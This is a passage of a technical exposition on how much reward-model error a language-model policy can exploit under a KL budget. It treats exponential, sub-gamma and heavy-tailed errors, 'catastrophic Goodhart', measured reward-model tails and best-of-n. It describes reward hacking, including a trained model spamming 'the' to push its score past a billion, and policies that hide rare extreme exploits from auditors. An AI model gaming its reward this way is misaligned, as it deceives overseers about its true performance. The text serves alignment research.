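Language models also rarely assign a probability of exactly zero. As Wahi notes, a model with finite internal scores gives every permitted sequence of tokens some positive probability, unless the software that generates text rules it out. A very small p is much weaker protection than zero. To keep the exploit's probability below 1 per cent at a budget of 1 nat, p would have to be no more than about 10⁻⁴⁶.

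A base policy can also give positive probability to actions that the people it imitates never take. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) gives a minimal example in which a trusted person never takes some action, an imitator takes it with a small probability, and the trained policy copies the imitator exactly. The trained policy then has zero KL divergence from the imitator but infinite KL divergence from the person.

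Their main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that considers every computable explanation of what it has seen and gives more weight to simpler ones. In an unprecedented situation, this imitator can't rule out that the person it imitates will start behaving in some simple new way. If describing the new behaviour takes Δ extra bits of program, the imitator gives it a share of at least 2^−Δ, so a policy can adopt it with a KL divergence of at most Δ log 2 nats from the imitator. This holds even if the person would never behave that way. At 20 bits the bound is 13.9 nats, about the saturation budget of the one-in-a-million exploit.

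## Exponential tails: error that grows in proportion to the budget

The error from a rare exploit stops growing once the policy uses the exploit in every answer, but many faults in a score come in degrees. Suppose a score adds a point for every flattering sentence, and under the base policy one answer in ten has at least one such sentence, one in ten of those has at least two, and so on. Each further point of error is ten times rarer, but a larger error is always possible. Such errors have an exponential tail, and when the KL budget D is large, the exploited error grows in proportion to D.

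### The exponential curve

Let the raw error y have density exp(−y) for y ≥ 0, so that its mean and variance are both 1. The average of exp(ty) under the base policy is

∫ exp(−(1 − t)y) dy = 1/(1 − t), for t < 1,

and the integral diverges for every t from 1 upward. The centred error is X = y − 1, and subtracting the mean multiplies the average by exp(−t). Hence

Λ(t) = −t − log(1 − t), for t < 1.

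The slope of Λ is t/(1 − t), which equals x when t = x/(1 + x). Substituting this t into tx − Λ(t) gives the rate function

I(x) = x − log(1 + x).

V(D) is therefore the positive solution x of x − log(1 + x) = D. The largest exploitable error is 3.5 with a budget of 2 nats, 10.4 with 8 nats, and 12.6 with 10 nats. For a normal error with the same variance, it would be 2, 4 and 4.47.

Tilting a normal error distribution shifts its mean but leaves its standard deviation unchanged. Tilting an exponential error distribution with mean 1 increases both. The tilted density is proportional to exp(−(1 − t)y), which is still exponential, with mean and standard deviation 1/(1 − t). At a KL divergence of 10 nats, both have risen from 1 to 13.6.

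The equation for V has a closed form in terms of the Lambert function, the inverse of w exp(w). Writing y for 1 + x turns it into (−y) exp(−y) = −exp(−1 − D), and so

V(D) = −1 − W₋₁(−exp(−1 − D)),

where W₋₁ is the branch of the function with values of −1 or less. Mishura, Ralchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Properties of the entropic risk measure EVaR in relation to selected distributions*, derived this for a risk measure used in finance, the entropic value at risk. It equals the base average plus V(D), at a confidence level of 1 − exp(−D), so a 95 per cent level corresponds to 3.0 nats. Their formula covers every gamma distribution, including the sum of k independent exponential errors, and for such a sum it agrees with the rule m V₁(D/m) for independent parts.

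### One unit of error per nat

For the exponential error, the matching tilt t stays below 1, so the slope of V, which is 1/t, always exceeds one unit of error per nat. The slope is 1.29 at 2 nats and 1.08 at 10, and it approaches 1 as the budget grows. For a normal error with the same variance, the slope is only 0.22 at 10 nats and keeps falling.

Any error whose Λ becomes infinite beyond some finite T > 0 behaves in the same way. No tilt above T can help in the formula for V, and Λ is never negative because X is centred. Therefore (D + Λ(t))/t is at least D/T for every usable t, and

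V(D) ≥ D/T

at every budget. In the other direction, any fixed t below T gives a straight-line ceiling with slope 1/t, so V(D)/D can't settle above 1/T. The long-run price of error thus depends only on how fast the tail shrinks. With an exponential tail, an error one unit larger is e times rarer, and one more nat pays for a factor of e.

In the flattery example, each further point is a tenth as likely as the last, so T = log 10 and the long-run slope is 0.43 points per nat. At 10 nats, the worst policy averages 5.5 flattering sentences per answer, up from 0.11.

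Adding up many exponential parts delays the linear growth until the budget is larger. For k parts, the normal formula √(2kD) exceeds D until the budget D reaches 2k nats. With 1,000 parts that is 2,000 nats, which is why their sum looked almost normal at a budget of 10 nats.

A penalty works much less well than a cap here. With t = 1/β, the exploited error under a penalty of β points per nat is

1/(β − 1), for β > 1.

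At β = 2 the exploited error is 1. At β = 1.1 it is 10, at a divergence of 7.6 nats, and at β = 1.01 it is 100. At β = 1 or below there is no maximum, because each additional nat adds more error than the penalty subtracts. If a developer sets β = 1.1 and the errors turn out to be 10 per cent larger than expected, the exploited error has no limit, whereas under a cap of 7.6 nats it would rise from 10 to 11.

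### The sub-gamma bound

Few errors are exactly exponential, but a bound with two constants covers a large family of them. Mroueh uses the term *sub-gamma* for a distribution with variance factor σ² and scale c > 0 if

Λ(t) ≤ σ²t² / (2(1 − ct)), for 0 < t < 1/c.

For small t this is the condition for a sub-Gaussian error. As t approaches 1/c the right-hand side goes to infinity, as it does for an exponential tail. The resulting bound is

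V(D) ≤ σ√(2D) + cD.

Mroueh takes it from a textbook, but a substitution proves it quickly. Write 1/t = c + s with s > 0. Then t/(1 − ct) equals 1/s, and the expression to minimise becomes

D/t + σ²t/(2(1 − ct)) = cD + sD + σ²/(2s).

The last two terms are smallest at s = σ/√(2D), where they add up to σ√(2D).

The square-root term is larger than the linear term until D = 2σ²/c². If σ is 3 points and c is half a point, the two are equal at 72 nats, and at 10 nats the bound is 13.4 + 5 = 18.4 points. The Bernstein bound for errors with a largest value a has the same form, with c = a/3, and it keeps growing with D even though the error can't exceed a. The linear term in a sub-gamma bound therefore doesn't imply that the true curve keeps rising.

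The exponential error is sub-gamma with σ = c = 1. Its series is Λ(t) = t²/2 + t³/3 + t⁴/4 + …, and replacing every denominator by 2 gives t²/(2(1 − t)). The ceiling is therefore √(2D) + D. Chatzigeorgiou (2016), in *Bounds on the Lambert function and their application to the outage analysis*, proved the same ceiling together with a floor, while working out when two wireless users gain by relaying each other's data:

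√(2D) + 2D/3 < V(D) < √(2D) + D.

The floor is the two-term expansion for small budgets, since an exponential error has third cumulant 2.

| Budget D (nats) | Normal error | Floor | Exponential error | Sub-gamma ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 2.08 | 2.15 | 2.41 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 3.33 | 3.51 | 4.00 |
| 8 | 4.00 | 9.33 | 10.44 | 12.00 |
| 10 | 4.47 | 11.14 | 12.61 | 14.47 |
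| 100 | 14.14 | 80.81 | 104.66 | 114.14 |

As the budget D grows, the true curve moves from near the floor to nearer the ceiling. At large budgets it is about D + log D, so the ceiling overestimates it by an amount that increases with D but becomes a smaller percentage of the true value.

Mroueh suggests that a base model whose reward has sub-gamma tails would raise the limit on what alignment can achieve. The extra cD is welcome if it is true value, but if it is proxy error, the proxy overrates the policy by that much more. You can't tell from the tail of the score which is responsible.

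### How the tail exponent sets the growth

Normal and exponential errors are two cases of a more general rule for base policies whose chance of an error above x falls like exp(−xᵃ). Chernoff's bound for a single draw gives half of the rule, a lower bound on V(D). If the base policy reaches x with probability exp(−D), Chernoff's bound implies that I(x) is at most D, so V(D) is at least x. A policy with a budget of D nats can therefore always *average* an error as large as the one a single base answer reaches with probability exp(−D). For these base policies, that error is about D^(1/a).

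The other half says that, for a above 1, a policy can't do much better. It follows from a theorem that Yuji Kasahara published in 1978. Cadena (2015), in *A note on Tauberian Theorems of Exponential Type*, derives it from a single result along with two relatives from the 1950s. Kołodziejek (2017), in *On perpetuities with light tails*, restates it in a form that suits V, for non-negative variables whose Λ is finite everywhere. Let k(x) be a function that grows roughly like a power of x above the first. Then −log P0(X > x) grows like k(x) if and only if Λ(t) grows like the Legendre transform of k, where "grows like" means that the ratio tends to 1. Transforming Λ once more gives the rate function, so I(x) also grows like k(x). With k(x) = xᵃ and a > 1,

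V(D) ≈ D^(1/a) for large D.

An eightfold increase in the budget multiplies the exploited error by 2 if a = 3, by 2.8 if a = 2, as for a normal error, and by 4 if a = 1.5. At a = 1, Kasahara's theorem no longer applies, but the argument with T does, and the error grows eightfold, like the budget. For a below 1, Λ is infinite at every positive t, and no positive budget sets a finite limit on the error.

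Some errors fall between the normal and exponential cases. If a score wrongly adds a point for each of many rare, independent features, its error is nearly Poisson, and −log P0(X > x) grows like x log x. This is slightly faster than x, so Λ is finite everywhere and V grows like D/log D. For a Poisson error with mean 1, the formula of Mishura and colleagues gives V(10) = 7.2, compared with 4.5 for a normal error and 12.6 for an exponential error with the same variance.

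Among 10,000 base answers with exponential errors, the largest raw error is about 9.8 on average. The worst policy at 10 nats has an *average* raw error of 13.6, which the base policy exceeds only about once in 800,000 answers. A tester must therefore extrapolate to predict V at that budget, and using a normal curve with the right variance would give about a third of the true exploitable error.

### Budgets at which no best policy exists

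For the plain exponential error, a tilted policy attains V(D) at every budget. A small change to the density removes this property. Let the raw error y have density proportional to

exp(−y)/(1 + y)³, for y ≥ 0.

Its base average is 0.354. The tilted density is proportional to exp(−(1 − t)y)/(1 + y)³, so for t above 1 it grows without limit and can't be a probability distribution. At t = 1 exactly, the exponential factor cancels and leaves 2/(1 + y)³, which is a proper density with mean 1. This is the last tilted policy. The log of the base average of exp(y) is 0.517, so the last policy's divergence is

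1 × 1 − 0.517 = 0.483 nats.

For KL budgets up to 0.483 nats, the usual tilted policies produce the largest error. No tilted policy can use a larger budget in full, and the infimum in the formula for V stays at t = 1. The upper bound on the average raw error is then D + 0.517, so V(D) = D + 0.163 after centring.

No policy attains this limit. Splitting the divergence at the last tilted policy π₁, as in the proof of the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, shows that a policy π that uses its whole budget has an average raw error of

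D + 0.517 − KL(π‖π₁).

Only π₁ could attain the limit, but its average error is just 1, so no policy attains it. Policies can still get arbitrarily close. Breuer and Csiszár, who call such cases pathological, prove this by treating π₁ as a new base policy. Under π₁ the error is heavy-tailed, because any further tilt makes the average of the exponential infinite. A policy can therefore raise the average error by any amount while moving arbitrarily little from π₁, by adding a little probability at very large errors.

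With a budget of 2 nats, the limit is 2.517. A policy can approach it by following π₁ most of the time and otherwise drawing from the part of π₁ above a high threshold. The policy gets closer to the limit as the threshold rises.

| Threshold for raw error | Probability of an answer above it | Average raw error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.8% | 2.409 |
| 100 | 0.76% | 2.491 |
| 1,000 | 0.076% | 2.513 |

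In the last row, about 60 per cent of the average error comes from fewer than one answer in a thousand. A tester who drew 1,000 answers from this policy would have a 47 per cent chance of seeing none of these rare answers, and would then probably report an average error near 1.

All policies that come close to the limit share this shape. *Almost Worst Case Distributions in Multiple Priors Models* (Csiszár and Breuer, 2015) proves that a policy within the budget whose average is within ε of the limit has a divergence of at most tε from the last tilted policy, π₁, which the paper calls the worst case localiser. Here t = 1, so a shortfall of 0.01 means a divergence of at most 0.01 nats. The localiser is the same at every budget above the critical one, so near-worst policies at 2 nats and at 20 nats give almost the same answers almost all the time, even though their average raw errors are about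 2.5 and 20.5. By Stein's lemma, if either policy has a shortfall of 0.01, an auditor would need roughly 1,400 answers or more to tell it from π₁ with a one-in-a-million chance of mistaking π₁ for it.

High averages that arise by chance have the same structure. *Entropic Projections and Dominating Points* (2007) works through an example of Csiszár's with almost the same density, exp(−y)/(1 + y³), in which there is no best policy for a sample with a very high average to resemble. Above the critical average, nearly all the draws follow the last tilted distribution. The rest of the average comes from a vanishing share of enormous draws, and one is enough. With the density used here, if 100 base answers happen to have an average error of 2.5, typically 99 of them average about 1 and the other has an error of about 150.

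If the density is proportional to exp(−y)/(1 + y)ᵇ, a critical budget exists only for b above 2, because only then does the tilted density at t = 1 have a finite mean. For b at or below 2, including the plain exponential case b = 0, the tilted averages rise without limit as t approaches 1, and every budget has a best policy. The cases b = 1.9 and b = 2.1 would be hard to tell apart from a sample, and their values of V are close at ordinary budgets.

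A real language model's errors have some largest value, so a best policy always exists. If that value is very large and the errors below it follow a density like this one, the best policy at 2 nats resembles the last row of the table.

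## Heavy-tailed error: a KL budget that sets no limit

With an exponential tail, each further unit of average error eventually requires a fixed number of nats of KL divergence. If the tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential, the number of nats required per unit falls toward zero. A policy can then reach an arbitrarily large average error within any positive KL budget.

### A rate function of zero

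The rate function I(x) is the supremum of tx − Λ(t) over t ≥ 0. For heavy-tailed error, Λ(t) is infinite for every positive t, so the supremum is attained at t = 0, where the expression is zero. Therefore I(x) = 0 for every x above the mean. The bound (D + Λ(t))/t is also infinite for every positive t, so it puts no limit on V(D) at any positive D.

Kwa and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that V(D) itself is infinite, which doesn't follow from an infinite upper bound. They construct policies that raise the probability of errors above a high threshold and keep the base policy's proportions on each side of it. For any target average error and any positive KL budget, some threshold gives a policy that reaches the target within the budget.

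Suppose the error exceeds x with probability x⁻² for every x from 1 upward, which makes its base average 2. Errors above 10,000 then have probability 10⁻⁸ and an average size of 20,000. A policy that raises their probability to 10⁻³ has a divergence of

0.001 log(10⁻³/10⁻⁸) + 0.999 log(0.999/(1 − 10⁻⁸)) = 0.0115 − 0.0010 = 0.0105 nats,

and its average error rises by about 0.001 × 20,000 = 20. With a higher threshold, the same 0.0105 nats allow much more.

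| Threshold | Base probability of a larger error | Probability the budget allows | Exploited error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.39% | 0.75 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 0.10% | 20 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹² | 0.055% | 1,100 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.032% | 650,000 |

To add c points to the average with errors of size x, a policy has to produce them with probability about c/x, which requires a KL divergence of roughly (c/x) log(1/P0(X > x)) nats. For a normal error, the logarithm grows like x², so larger errors require more KL. For an exponential tail, it grows like x, so the required KL stays near a constant. For the heavy-tailed error here, the logarithm is 2 log x, so the required KL shrinks to zero as x grows.

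Breuer and Csiszár prove the result differently, assuming only that Λ(t) is infinite for every positive t. They delete all errors above a high cut-off and tilt the remaining distribution. As the cut-off rises, the deletion adds less and less KL divergence, and smaller and smaller tilts can produce an ever larger average error.

A penalty doesn't help. The best value under a penalty of β points per nat is βΛ(1/β), which is infinite for every β.

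Some policies within the budget even have infinite average error. If a policy's errors exceed x with probability 1/x, its average error is infinite, yet its divergence from the base policy in the example is only 1 − log 2 ≈ 0.307 nats. A policy that answers this way one time in a hundred and otherwise follows the base policy also has infinite average error, and its divergence is at most 0.0031 nats.

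In *What's in a ball?*, Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer (2015) describe the same behaviour for heavy-tailed models of financial loss. They call the resulting worst case overly pessimistic, unless one accepts that the true expected loss may be infinite. But for a developer who has capped a policy's divergence, an infinite worst case is correct.

### What happens to true value

Theorem 3 extends Theorem 1 from the distribution of a single number to a language model that writes one token at a time. It assumes that each token is appended to the text so far, that the score depends only on the finished text, and that scores under the base policy are heavy-tailed with a finite average. Then, for any chosen score and any positive divergence, there is a token-by-token policy with a higher average score and a smaller divergence.

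Theorem 2 covers light-tailed quantities, those for which Λ(t) is finite at some positive t. A KL budget limits how far their average can rise, and this limit goes to zero as the budget does. The result follows from the Donsker–Varadhan inequality and requires no assumption about how error and true value are related.

Kwa and colleagues combine the two theorems to show that if true value is light-tailed and errors make the score heavy-tailed, there are policies whose average score goes to infinity while their divergence goes to zero. The average true value of these policies approaches a level no higher than the base policy's. They call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. The conclusion depends on true value being light-tailed. In the comments on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a blog post that presents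 the same results, an author replies that if true value and the score are both heavy-tailed, either average could take almost any value at arbitrarily low KL.

Theorem 4 is the optimistic result, but it requires more assumptions. Error and true value must be independent and both light-tailed under the base policy. True value must also have no upper limit, and the score must have a continuous distribution. Under these assumptions, the best policy's average true value grows without limit as the penalty weight β falls toward zero.

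The best policy multiplies each answer's probability by exp(t × score), with t = 1/β, and this factor equals exp(t × true value) × exp(t × error). If true value and error are independent, the policy tilts each separately, so true value rises just as it would without error. This argument needs a best policy to exist at every β, which requires Λ to be finite for every t. An exactly exponential tail is therefore too heavy.

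Kwa and colleagues say that real reward models seem to violate independence, and they give an example where this limits the average true value. True value has a standard normal distribution. Answers with a true value between −1 and 1 have normal errors with standard deviation 2, and all other answers have no error. The errors average zero at every level of true value, so the score is unbiased. But tilting multiplies the probability of the middle group by about exp(2t²) through its errors alone, while the other answers gain at most a factor of about exp(t²/2). At large t nearly every answer comes from the middle group, so the average true value can't settle above 1.

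### What some policy can do and what training finds

Theorem 1 proves that such policies exist, but not that training produces them. Kwa and colleagues note that other kinds of policies can also score highly. They think that under a KL penalty, score and divergence will more likely both keep growing, in which case true value may grow too.

Lyu and colleagues used a training run of 76,800 answers. In a run of that size, with the example's tail of x⁻², a policy that stayed at its starting point would produce about eight answers with errors above 100, but the chance of even one error above 10,000 would be about 1 in 1,300. Training would have to reach the larger errors by first making smaller ones more likely, which works only if that also makes larger ones more likely.

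Kwa and colleagues built a case where this happens by training Pythia 1B, a small language model, on a reward model's score plus an artificial heavy-tailed error based on how many times "the" appeared. They adjusted the KL penalty toward a target of 0.5 and did not clip the score. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" more than usual. Later its answers contained the word a very large number of times, and the score passed one billion. The run shows that training can reach extreme values of a heavy-tailed error when each step toward them raises the score. It does not reproduce the policy of Theorem 1, which would give ordinary answers almost all the time.

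In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) made a real reward model's scores heavy-tailed by raising their absolute values to the sixth, eighth or tenth power and keeping the sign. This leaves the ranking of any two answers unchanged. With a KL penalty, the transformed score generally kept rising as the policy moved away from the base policy, while the rating from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. Here too, the damage came at larger divergences, not near zero. The experiment also shows that tail weight depends on the scale of a score, so two reward models can agree on every comparison while one has light tails and the other heavy ones.

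A cap might not protect true value either. Kwa and colleagues imagine a policy that can adjust the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits the score, and how large the errors are when it does. Once rare exploits supply most of the average score, making them less frequent reduces that average a lot, while making ordinary answers worse reduces it only a little. A policy that needs to reduce its divergence will therefore lower the quality of its ordinary answers first. Kwa and colleagues present this as a toy model and do not prove that training behaves this way.

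Developers may notice the exploits. The blog post originally said that it could be impossible to tell such a policy from the base policy by observing its actions. One reader objected that training would have to produce some of the extreme answers, and their scores would stand out. The authors changed "impossible" to "difficult" and said that they were mainly worried about future training methods in which people can't observe the reward outliers. In the example, someone who read 1,000 answers from the policy at 0.0105 nats would have a 37 per cent chance of seeing no error above 10,000. A log of the scores could reveal such an error immediately, because a typical error is about 2.

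### Measured tails

Kwa and colleagues measured two reward models in 2024, an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. Both scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. Starling also scored 16,000 texts generated by the language model Llama 7B-chat, each up to 133 tokens long.

Kwa and colleagues plotted the scores against normal and exponential distributions and computed the Hill estimator, which estimates the exponent of a power-law tail from the largest values in a sample. The estimate should stabilize if the tail follows a power law. The Pythia scores looked approximately normal. Starling's scores for the Llama texts also looked approximately normal, and their Hill estimate did not stabilize. Starling's scores for random tokens were less clear, with tails heavier than a normal distribution's and an outlier in one plot. Kwa and colleagues gave more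 weight to the Llama texts, because a language model is a more realistic base policy than random tokens, and concluded that the scores were consistent with light tails.

Random sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also searched for high scores directly. Their method, Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, repeatedly changes tokens to raise the score. The best sequence it found scored 2.2377, compared with an average of 0.3329 for Llama's own texts, and its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that used this sequence 1 per cent of the time would have a divergence of

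0.01 × (log 0.01 + 1,339.7) = 13.35 nats,

and its average score would rise by only 0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329) = 0.019. (The paper prints 0.0257, the result if the average were −0.3329.) That is about 700 nats per point. If the scores were normal, a tilted policy with the same divergence would gain more than five standard deviations. The search therefore found no cheap exploit, but it aimed for high scores, not for high scores in text that Llama was likely to write.

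These measurements are of the score, but V depends on the error. Kwa and colleagues consider a light-tailed score a strong indication of light-tailed error, though they acknowledge that heavy tails in error and true value could cancel. Error can be measured more directly on problems with checkable answers. All wrong answers to such a problem have the same true value, so any variation in their scores is error. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) used six newer reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem and a language model. Correct answers had higher average scores, but wrong answers often had the larger variance. Extreme-value distributions fitted one set of scores reasonably well, but that family includes both heavy and light tails, so the fit alone doesn't show which kind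 these reward models have.

Zhang and colleagues report that common open reward models look approximately light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They also trained a policy, under a KL penalty, to attack one of the newer models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, by feeding it token sequences directly. Under that policy, however, the average of exp(t × score) grew faster with t than it would for a normal distribution. Λ uses the tail under the base policy, not the trained one, but the result still shows that very high scores exist and that training can reach them.

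Estimates of tail shape are also easy to get wrong. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, fitted a tail index to toxicity scores from a classifier rather than a reward model. The index is positive for power laws, zero for exponential decay and negative for a tail with a hard upper end. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts per condition, adding noise to a language model's inputs seemed to raise the index by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. The raw scores lie between 0 and 1, and fits to them gave indices of about 0.9 to 1.2, which suggested very heavy tails. After a transformation that removed the bounds, the estimates lay between −0.18 and 0. By Zhou's calculation, detecting a difference of 0.1 between two indices takes at least 1,570 values above the threshold in each sample, or about 31,400 prompts if the threshold is the 95th percentile.

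Even an accurate index of zero would not show that Λ(t) is finite for any positive t, because a lognormal distribution has index zero and its Λ(t) is infinite for every positive t. No finite sample can show that Λ is finite either, because the sample average of exp(tX) is always finite, even when Λ(t) is infinite.

### Scores with a maximum

A real language model's errors have a maximum, so Λ is finite everywhere. Kwa and colleagues accept this, but they call an error effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches sufficiently large values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over its actual range. V is then finite but can still be very large even when the KL budget is small.

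If every error above one million in the same x⁻² tail is set to one million, the base average is still 2 and the standard deviation is about 5. The largest error then has probability 10⁻¹², so the saturation budget is 27.6 nats. Minimising (D + Λ(t))/t numerically gives the following values.

| Budget D (nats) | Exploitable error V(D) | Normal formula σ√(2D) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 527 | 0.7 |
| 0.1 | 4,720 | 2.2 |
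| 1 | 42,700 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 387,000 | 22 |

The capped error behaves much like a rare exploit worth a million points. The best policy puts nearly all of its extra probability on errors at or just below the cap. A KL budget of a hundredth of a nat can raise the average error from 2 to more than 500.

V depends mostly on the cap. At 1 nat it is 16 with a cap of 100 and about 359,000 with a cap of ten million, although the three distributions are identical below 100. A tester who drew 10,000 answers would usually see a largest error of around 100, and could not tell a cap of one million from a cap of ten million. Kruse and colleagues similarly object that the choice of where to cut off the tail of a financial model is always somewhat arbitrary. For a reward model, the network determines the maximum, but a tester needs some way other than sampling to bound it.

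Developers can also clip the scores, which limits how much an extreme answer can gain. If true value is itself heavy-tailed, clipping discards useful information. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose clipped reward would not reflect the size of very large gains and losses. They also warn against applying a bounded function to the *average* score instead of to each score. With heavy-tailed errors, a policy could bring that function close to its maximum with almost no divergence, and a KL penalty would then favour policies that leave true value roughly unchanged. Kruse and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues, propose replacing KL with divergences, such as Rényi divergence, that penalise large increases in probability more strongly.

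### When one term makes the sum

Heavy tails also change how a large total arises. Suppose 100 independent answers have errors with the uncapped x⁻² tail, and those errors add up to 10,000 points more than expected. A single error of about 10,000 would be enough, and the probability that some answer has one is roughly 100 × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁻⁶. Two errors above 5,000 would also be enough. There are 4,950 pairs of answers, and both errors in a given pair are that large with probability (4 × 10⁻⁸)², which gives a total of about 8 × 10⁻¹², so the single error is more than 100,000 times as likely.

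With normal errors, the likeliest way to reach a large total is to share the excess equally. With exponential errors, the probability density of two errors depends only on their sum, so no way of sharing it is favoured. With heavier tails, one term usually supplies nearly everything. Probabilists call this the *principle of a single big jump*, and *Big jump principle for heavy-tailed random walks with correlated increments* (2021) dates its first formulation to 1964. As *Laplace's first law of errors applied to diffusive motion* (2024) states it, the probability that the sum exceeds a very high level is asymptotically the probability that its largest term does:

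P0(sum > x) ≈ P0(largest term > x) ≈ n P0(X > x).

The principle holds for subexponential distributions, a broad class of heavy-tailed distributions. *A note on limiting behaviour of constrained sums of two variables* (2015) shows that similar behaviour can occur with lighter tails. The density exp(−y)/(1 + y)³ is an example.

For an average that exceeds its mean by a points, the total has to exceed its mean by na. With the x⁻² tail, the probability is therefore about

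n × (na)⁻² = 1/(na²).

For a = 10 this is 1 in 10,000 with 100 answers and 1 in 100,000 with 1,000 answers. Ten times as many answers make the high average only ten times rarer, whereas an exponential rate would raise the probability to the tenth power. *Large deviations for sums of multivariate stretched-exponential random variables* (2026) notes that Cramér's classical theory does not apply to heavy-tailed distributions, which fail his moment condition. Here −(1/n) log P0 tends to zero for every a, matching I(x) = 0. This exponent is the same for averages of 10 and 1,000, so it doesn't show how much rarer the second is.

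Adding up many small errors does not limit the error a policy can exploit if their tails are heavy. Suppose an answer's error is the sum of 1,000 independent parts, each with a tail probability that falls as x⁻³. Each part has finite variance, so by the central limit theorem a histogram of ordinary totals would look close to a bell curve. At 10 nats, the normal formula would limit the exploited error to 4.47 standard deviations, but V is infinite because a policy can exploit a single part without changing the other 999.

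If the parts are correlated, the largest term may also affect others. In the correlated random walks of the 2021 paper, a big jump affects the steps that follow it, and a large total includes those effects. A language model's errors could behave similarly if one badly overrated passage made the model likely to continue in the same way.

A tester who finds a high average error in a batch of base-policy answers can check whether one answer caused it by removing the answer with the largest error. If the tail is heavy, the average of the rest will usually be close to its typical value. If the errors are light-tailed and the batch is large, removing one answer will change little, because the whole batch has shifted toward the tilted policy.

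## Selecting from the base policy's samples: the top fraction and best-of-n

V(D) is a worst case over every policy within the KL budget, including policies that no training run would find. A cruder way to get large errors, which requires no training, is to draw answers from the base policy and keep the most overrated ones. The resulting error is within a few per cent of V(D) when errors are normally distributed, but far smaller than V(D) when they come from a rare exploit.

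### Keeping the worst fraction

Suppose a new policy keeps only the fraction q of the base policy's answers with the largest errors and leaves their relative proportions unchanged. Each kept answer becomes 1/q times as likely, so the log-ratio of the new policy to the base policy is log(1/q) for every answer the new policy can give. The KL divergence is the average of this log-ratio under the new policy, so it is also log(1/q). Setting q = exp(−D) makes the KL divergence exactly D nats, provided no answers tie at the cut-off. A limit of 10 nats therefore allows the policy to keep only one answer in 22,026.

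AI safety researchers call this kind of policy a *quantilizer*. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines it as drawing from the top q-quantile of a base distribution, in proportion to the base probabilities. A quantilizer normally ranks outcomes by how desirable they seem, but here we rank them by error because we want the worst case.

With normal errors and 10 nats, the cut-off is 3.91σ and the kept answers average 4.14σ, while V(10) is 4.47σ. The tilted policy reaches this higher average because it has no sharp cut-off. About 29 per cent of its answers have errors below 3.91σ, but half have errors above 4.47σ, compared with 9 per cent of the kept answers.

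### Value-at-risk and its two relatives

In finance, if X is a loss, the cut-off is called the *value-at-risk*, the loss exceeded with probability exp(−D). The average loss beyond the cut-off is the *conditional value-at-risk*. V(D) plus the base average is the *entropic value-at-risk*, which Amir Ahmadi-Javid introduced in 2012 and Mishura and colleagues calculated for exponential errors.

| Error distribution, D = 10 nats | Cut-off | Average beyond it | V(D) |
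|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, σ = 1 | 3.91 | 4.14 | 4.47 |
| Exponential, σ = 1 | 9.00 | 10.00 | 12.61 |
| Heavy-tailed, probability x⁻² of exceeding x | 146 | 295 | infinite |

The numbers always come in this order. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (Marthe, Bounan and colleagues, 2025) explains that Ahmadi-Javid obtained the entropic measure by setting Chernoff's bound equal to the chosen probability and solving for the loss. For a single draw, the bound implies that I(x) is at most D at the cut-off x, so the cut-off can't exceed V(D).

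A small change to Chernoff's proof gives the same limit for the average. Let a be the average error of the worst fraction. The exponential function is convex, so for any t > 0, exp(ta) is at most the average of exp(tX) over that fraction. This in turn is at most the base policy's average of exp(tX) divided by exp(−D), because leaving out the other answers only removes positive terms. Hence

exp(ta) ≤ exp(Λ(t) + D), or a ≤ (D + Λ(t))/t.

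Since this holds for every t > 0, a is at most the infimum, which is V(D).

*Remark on the Paper "Entropic Value-at-Risk"* (Delbaen, 2015) compares the sets of distributions behind the two averages. For policies, the conditional value-at-risk is the largest average error of any policy that makes no answer more than exp(D) times as likely as the base policy does. The log-ratio of such a policy never exceeds D, so its average is also at most D and the policy is within the KL budget. A KL limit allows more policies because it restricts only the average log-ratio, so a policy can multiply the probability of a few answers by far more than exp(D) if it multiplies others by less.

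That freedom matters most when the tail is heavy. For the x⁻² distribution, the average over the worst fraction is finite, but the KL budget sets no limit on the average a policy can reach. Marthe and colleagues similarly note that approximations based on exponential averages are more accurate for light tails.

If an answer's error grows but stays below the cut-off, neither the cut-off nor the average beyond it changes. But Ahmadi-Javid and Fallah-Tafti (2017), in *Portfolio Optimization with Entropic Value-at-Risk*, describe the entropic measure as strictly monotone when the distribution is continuous, so V(D) then reflects mild errors as well as extreme ones.

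### The divergence of best-of-n

Developers rarely know the cut-off. They can instead use *best-of-n*, which draws n answers from the base policy and returns the one with the highest score.

Its divergence takes only a few lines to derive if the score is continuous, so that ties have probability zero. Let u be an answer's rank, the probability that a fresh base answer scores lower. Under the base policy, u is uniform between 0 and 1. The largest of n such ranks is below u with probability uⁿ, so its density is nuⁿ⁻¹. This density is also the factor by which best-of-n multiplies the probability of an answer with rank u. The divergence is the average of its logarithm under best-of-n:

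KL = log n + (n − 1) E[log u].

For the largest of n uniform ranks, −log u has an exponential distribution with mean 1/n. Therefore

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The result doesn't depend on the shape of the score's distribution. Best-of-2 costs 0.19 nats, best-of-100 costs 3.62 and best-of-10,000 costs 8.21.

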